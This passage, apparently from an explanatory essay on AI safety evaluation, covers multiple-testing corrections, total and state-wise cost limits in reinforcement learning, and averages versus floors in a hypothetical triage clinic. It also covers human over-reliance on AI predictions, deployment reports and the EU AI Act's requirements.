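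Dividing the error rate this way is too strict for an evaluator who is looking for problems. Suppose the evaluator tests whether each situation's failure rate is above 2% and calculates a *p-value*, the chance of seeing at least as many failures if the rate were exactly 2%. The five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.040, and the rest are above 0.2. Without a correction, the limit is 0.05 and the evaluator would flag all five situations. Dividing the 5% by 20 lowers the limit to 0.0025, and the evaluator would flag only the first.

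The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, one of Jin and Ren's selection rules, is a compromise that limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged situations that are false alarms. For a limit of 10%, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with a threshold of 0.10 × 1/20, the second with 0.10 × 2/20, and so on. The evaluator then finds the largest p-value that is within its threshold and flags that situation and all those with smaller p-values. The fourth p-value, 0.018, is below its threshold of 0.020, but the fifth, 0.040, is above 0.025, so the evaluator flags four situations. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive correlation.

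It makes sense to set a generous limit on false alarms in such a search, because a false alarm usually leads only to another round of testing, while people can die if a problem is missed. Retesting also gives a less biased estimate of how often the system fails in the flagged situations. The evaluator picked those situations because the system failed in them many times, so the failure rates from the first test are likely to be too high.

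## Setting limits and deciding whether to deploy

Once an evaluator has a failure rate for each situation, someone has to decide whether the system is good enough to use, usually by setting a limit. Unlike a separate limit for each situation, a limit on total harm lets a good record in one situation make up for a bad one in another. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards, have studied both kinds of limit because they want to train robots to stay within them.

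### Two limits from reinforcement learning

The standard formulation is the *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step t, the program is in a situation s_t and takes an action a_t, which earns a reward and may incur a cost C. It has to collect as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost within a limit d:

E[ sum over all steps of γ^t × C(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

As before, a γ below 1 makes later steps count for less. The alternative, which Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) survey in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is a *state-wise* limit w on the cost of every step:

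C(s_t, a_t) ≤ w at every step t

Their example is a robot that is holding a glass and is allowed to let go only over a stable surface. If it lets go anywhere else and the glass breaks, being careful the rest of the time doesn't repair it.

Suppose a delivery robot takes 100 steps on each trip, and γ is 1. It incurs no cost on 99 of them and a cost of 5 on the other, when it drives too close to children at a school crossing. The robot meets a limit of 10 on the total but fails a limit of 1 on each step. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the total limit doesn't even guarantee that each trip stays under 10, because it applies to the average over trips. A robot that incurs no cost on most trips could occasionally do something terrible and still meet the limit.

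A strict enough state-wise limit also caps the total. If the limit is 0.1 per step, the total over 100 steps can't exceed 10. For tasks with no fixed end, *MDPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition as w ≤ (1 − γ)d, where w is the state-wise limit, d is the limit on the discounted total and γ is the discount factor. In its experiments with simulated robot hands, γ was 0.998 and d was 35, so w would have had to be 0.07 or less. The experiments used a w of 1 and therefore needed both limits.

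They also tried each limit alone on two of the tasks. With only the total limit, the hands kept each episode's total under control but had more violations at single steps, because a brief violation adds little to the total. With only the state-wise limit, violations fell, but the hands generally learned more slowly and less steadily.

A limit on total cost can do more than these examples suggest if the designer chooses the costs well. In a method from *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each unsafe step costs slightly less than 1 and each safe step earns a small credit. For a trip of 100 steps and a target of 1%, the credit is 0.0001, so the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus 0.01. Keeping the expected total at or below zero means at most 0.01 unsafe steps per trip on average, so the chance of any unsafe step on a trip is at most 1%. This guarantee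 is useful, but it still averages over trips. If 1% of trips involve a crisis, a robot that takes one unsafe step in every crisis and none elsewhere would satisfy it.

### What the limits do in training

Developers training language models for safety have often set a limit on the average cost of a model's responses, where a higher cost means a less safe response. *Safe RLHF* (2023) did so because it is hard to guarantee that every possible response to a prompt is safe. Under such a limit, safe responses can offset unsafe ones, a problem that Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, any cost above zero is unsafe, and a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes, although half its answers are unsafe.

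Their remedy is to count every negative cost as zero. The average in the example becomes 2.5, and extra caution on one prompt no longer offsets an unsafe response to another. They tested this on a model that already met the average limit but gave unsafe responses to nearly half the prompts. Further training with the average limit made it no safer, while training with their remedy reduced unsafe responses.

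A plain failure rate is less prone to this problem because a success counts as zero however safe it is. But any slack under the limit has the same effect. System A would pass a limit of 0.5% on the pooled average despite its 20% failure rate in crises.

State-wise limits are harder to train for because every step has its own constraint. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) limits the highest cost in each episode instead. The program records the worst cost so far and adds to it only when a step is worse. If the costs are 0, 2, 1 and 5, the additions are 0, 2, 0 and 3, which sum to the maximum of 5. This method brought costs close to zero on most of the paper's simulated robot tasks, while older methods built around total cost did not. The guarantee covers only the expected maximum, so single violations can still happen.

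Their humanoid robot was an exception that matters for the argument over limits. It had the lowest cost per step of any method, but a higher cost per episode than several others. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its longer, more cautious routes around hazards, which gave each episode more steps in which to accumulate cost.

Much of the later work tries to vary caution with the program's current state. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single penalty for the whole environment usually makes a robot too cautious in safe states and still unsafe in dangerous ones. They train a second network to set the penalty for each state. Across eight simulated tasks, their method had the best overall combination of reward and safety, though they had relaxed the limit from 0 to 0.1 to avoid excessive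 caution.

A state-wise limit also has to account for the situations an action could lead to. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as safe only if its own cost is within the limit and a safe action remains available in every situation it could lead to. Sending a patient home from a hospital ward breaks no limit at that moment, but it may leave nobody able to act safely an hour later.

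### Totals against floors

A *floor* is a minimum standard that a system must meet in every situation. It can conflict with a limit on the total number of failures, as a hypothetical clinic shows. The clinic sees 100,000 adults a year, and a failure is a patient who is seriously harmed because the clinic underestimated the urgency of the case. Its staff can do triage on their own or with one of two AI systems, P and Q.

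| Failures per year | Patients | Staff alone | Staff with P | Staff with Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and low blood pressure | 500 | 100 (20%) | 150 (30%) | 75 (15%) |
| Chest pain | 1,500 | 150 (10%) | 60 (4%) | 120 (8%) |
| Other complaints | 98,000 | 98 (0.1%) | 49 (0.05%) | 98 (0.1%) |
| All patients | 100,000 | 348 (0.35%) | 259 (0.26%) | 293 (0.29%) |

Both systems meet a limit of 0.3% on the pooled average, and P has the lower total, but neither meets a limit of 10% failures in every situation. A clinic that applied the 10% limit would continue with staff alone, who exceed it by more than Q does, and 55 more patients a year would be harmed than with Q.

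The case for using the average is that total expected harm is a sum, so a rule based on anything else will sometimes lead to more harm. The humanoid robot's longer routes had the same effect.

But the sum depends on its weights, and people are rarely sure of them. Compared with staff alone, P prevents 139 failures but causes 50 more among the patients with fever and low blood pressure. It does more good than harm unless a failure in that group counts more than 2.8 times as much as an ordinary one. The break-even weight between P and Q is only about 1.5, and few people could say with confidence whether the right weight is above or below that.

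P also changes who is harmed, because the 50 additional patients who come to harm under it are not among the 139 it spares. P lowers risk only for people with roughly average odds, so the average cannot be defended to everyone on the grounds that nobody knows in advance what illness they will have. Anyone whose chance of arriving with fever and low blood pressure is above about 1.4% per visit, compared with an average of 0.5%, is worse off with P than with staff alone. People with weakened immune systems may know they are in this group.

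Some harms are also irreversible. Averaging makes sense for a billing system, which can refund an overcharge later, but a death cannot be reversed. Irreversibility also affects how much evidence the clinic needs before deployment. The clinic can try out a system whose mistakes it can correct and withdraw it if the record is poor, but if the mistakes kill people, it needs most of the evidence beforehand.

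These are good arguments for a floor, but not for a fixed floor of 10%, which would leave the patients it was meant to protect with a failure rate of 20% instead of 15%. A better floor for this decision is to require that the system do no worse than the baseline in the same situation. Q meets this requirement, but P doesn't. Choosing Q over P means 34 more failures a year in total, but it avoids leaving the sickest patients worse off than under the baseline so that others can benefit.

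The clinic can often avoid this trade-off. If nurses use P for everyone except patients with fever and low blood pressure, and rely on their own judgement for those patients, failures fall to 209, fewer than if they used either system for everyone. Nurses need only a thermometer and a blood pressure cuff to recognise those patients before consulting P. Totals and floors conflict seriously only when nobody can tell the situations apart in time, so an evaluator should first ask whether restricting when the system is used would remove the conflict.

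Floors also take more data to verify. The clinic would need about 900 patients with fever and low blood pressure in each group, more than it sees in three years, to have an 80% chance of detecting that Q's 15% is better than the staff's 20%.

### The baseline in the same situation

A floor set by the baseline works only if the system and the baseline are compared in the same situation. Q fails 15% of the time in a situation where the staff fail more often, but comparing it with the staff's pooled average of 0.35% would make it look far worse than them. Aviation engineers avoid this mistake by calculating the risk ratio on identical encounters.

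Comparisons with a baseline have also become common in *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain that developers often lack a fixed right answer to test against, so they argue that the system is no worse than what it replaces. But the people or software being replaced may never have been certified, and the comparison offers little assurance if they performed badly or nobody measured their performance. The evaluator also has to identify the alternative before making the comparison. For a suicidal person who opens a chatbot at night, it could be a helpline, a friend or nothing.

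### Testing the person together with the system

The columns for P and Q count failures by staff who use the system, because a clinic can't infer those from the system's accuracy alone. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a study that shows why. In it, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction of the chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

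The researchers scored how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A 100% drop means that participants were equally worried about emergencies and other cases, and a larger drop means that they were more worried about the other cases. Adding notes to the predictions made no significant difference.

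An average would hide this. At the midpoints of those ranges, predictions that misled nurses in one case out of ten would still improve their performance by about 43% overall, and the average effect would stay positive until more than a third of predictions were misleading. The exact figures may not apply to an experienced ward, because nearly all the participants were students and real predictions would fall between the two extremes. Participants had easily handled some of the algorithm's worst cases without it, which should worry a hospital.

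In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) disputes a laboratory safety benchmark whose developers judged current models unsafe because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that a laboratory would use such a model to check a person's work. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards, the AI notices 70%, and their mistakes are independent, then even this flawed check cuts the share of missed hazards from 20% to 6% (0.20 × 0.30). Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

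Who is right in this disagreement depends on what people do when the AI gives no warning. If the researcher acts on every warning, the pair misses 6% of hazards only if the researcher still notices 80% of those the AI misses. That share will fall if the absence of a warning reassures the researcher. The pair remains safer than the researcher alone as long as the researcher misses fewer than two-thirds of the hazards the AI misses. If the researcher trusts the AI completely, the pair misses 30% of all hazards, which is worse than the 20% the researcher misses alone.

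Radpour accepts that uncritical deference is the most dangerous case, and the nurses' results suggest that it can happen without anyone deciding to defer. But whether the AI improves safety also depends on how often people fail without it. In another of Radpour's examples, a tired researcher on a night shift notices only half of all hazards. Even complete trust in the AI would reduce that failure rate from 50% to 30%, so the tool could help at night even if it did harm during the day.

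An evaluator can settle the question for a particular use by measuring how people perform with and without the system, separately on cases where it is right and where it is wrong. The nurse study recommends a similar approach and acknowledges that such tests are slow and expensive. Its researchers are also developing software for these tests, so they have an interest in the method, but a cheaper test of the system alone seems unlikely to reveal the effect.

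### A minimal report

A buyer needs only a page of information to make these comparisons. The example below extends the evaluation contract to a system used in several situations, using invented test results for Q.

| Item | Example for staff using Q |
|---|---|
| Use rule | Nurses consult Q for every adult at check-in |
| Situations | Fever and low blood pressure; chest pain; other complaints |
| Exposure | 400, 400 and 4,000 patients |
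| Conditional failure rates, with 95% intervals | 15% (12% to 19%); 8% (6% to 11%); 0.1% (0.03% to 0.26%) |
| Severity | Death or lasting damage in 20 of 60, 6 of 32 and 0 of 4 failures |
| Baseline | Staff alone, on similar patients: 20%, 10% and 0.1% |
| Use outside the table | 3% of consultations, mostly children and telephone enquiries |
| Re-evaluate when | Use outside the table passes 5%, nurses start consulting Q selectively, or the supplier changes the model |

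The page shows two weaknesses in the evidence. With 400 patients in each group, Q's advantage for fever and low blood pressure falls just short of statistical significance by the usual standard, so the evidence is encouraging but not proof. The clinic also has no evidence about the 3%. If that share grew to 20%, every figure in the table could still be correct, but the clinic would learn little from them about a fifth of its use.

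Triggers for re-evaluation work best when they are based on the point at which the deployment decision would change. P leads to fewer total failures than staff alone only while patients with fever and low blood pressure make up less than about 1.4% of visits. A clinic that chose P could set its trigger at 1% to leave time for a new test. Changes to the model need a separate trigger because, as Lee and colleagues note, a supplier may update a language model without telling the organisations that use it.

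According to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care*, reporting standards for clinical trials of AI already stress the system's version, how people interact with it and changes in the data. The review also warns that a tool which reduces prescribing can look safe on crude measures while denying patients treatment they need. The severity row should therefore include harm from help that the system withheld. The American Medical Association's *AI tool evaluation guide* prompts doctors choosing a product to check whether it reflects their own patients and setting, and whether there is a plan for monitoring and updates.

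### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places most of its technical requirements on "high-risk" systems, including those for triaging emergency patients. The Act does not apply to systems built exclusively for military use, so it would not cover a model designed only to advise commanders in a nuclear crisis.

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to specify its intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy for that purpose, and the provider must state that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions, along with performance for particular groups of people where appropriate. A use rule and a list of situations would fit naturally under these requirements. But the Act sets no general numerical limit and doesn't explicitly require providers to report accuracy by situation,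 so a provider could plausibly declare a pooled average and leave the buyer to ask for the breakdown.

Article 14 requires human oversight. AI Frontiers criticizes it for not examining how AI changes people's decisions. Article 14 does say that overseers should be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system. But the nurses did not reliably notice when a prediction was wrong, so a general awareness of over-reliance may do little to protect their patients.
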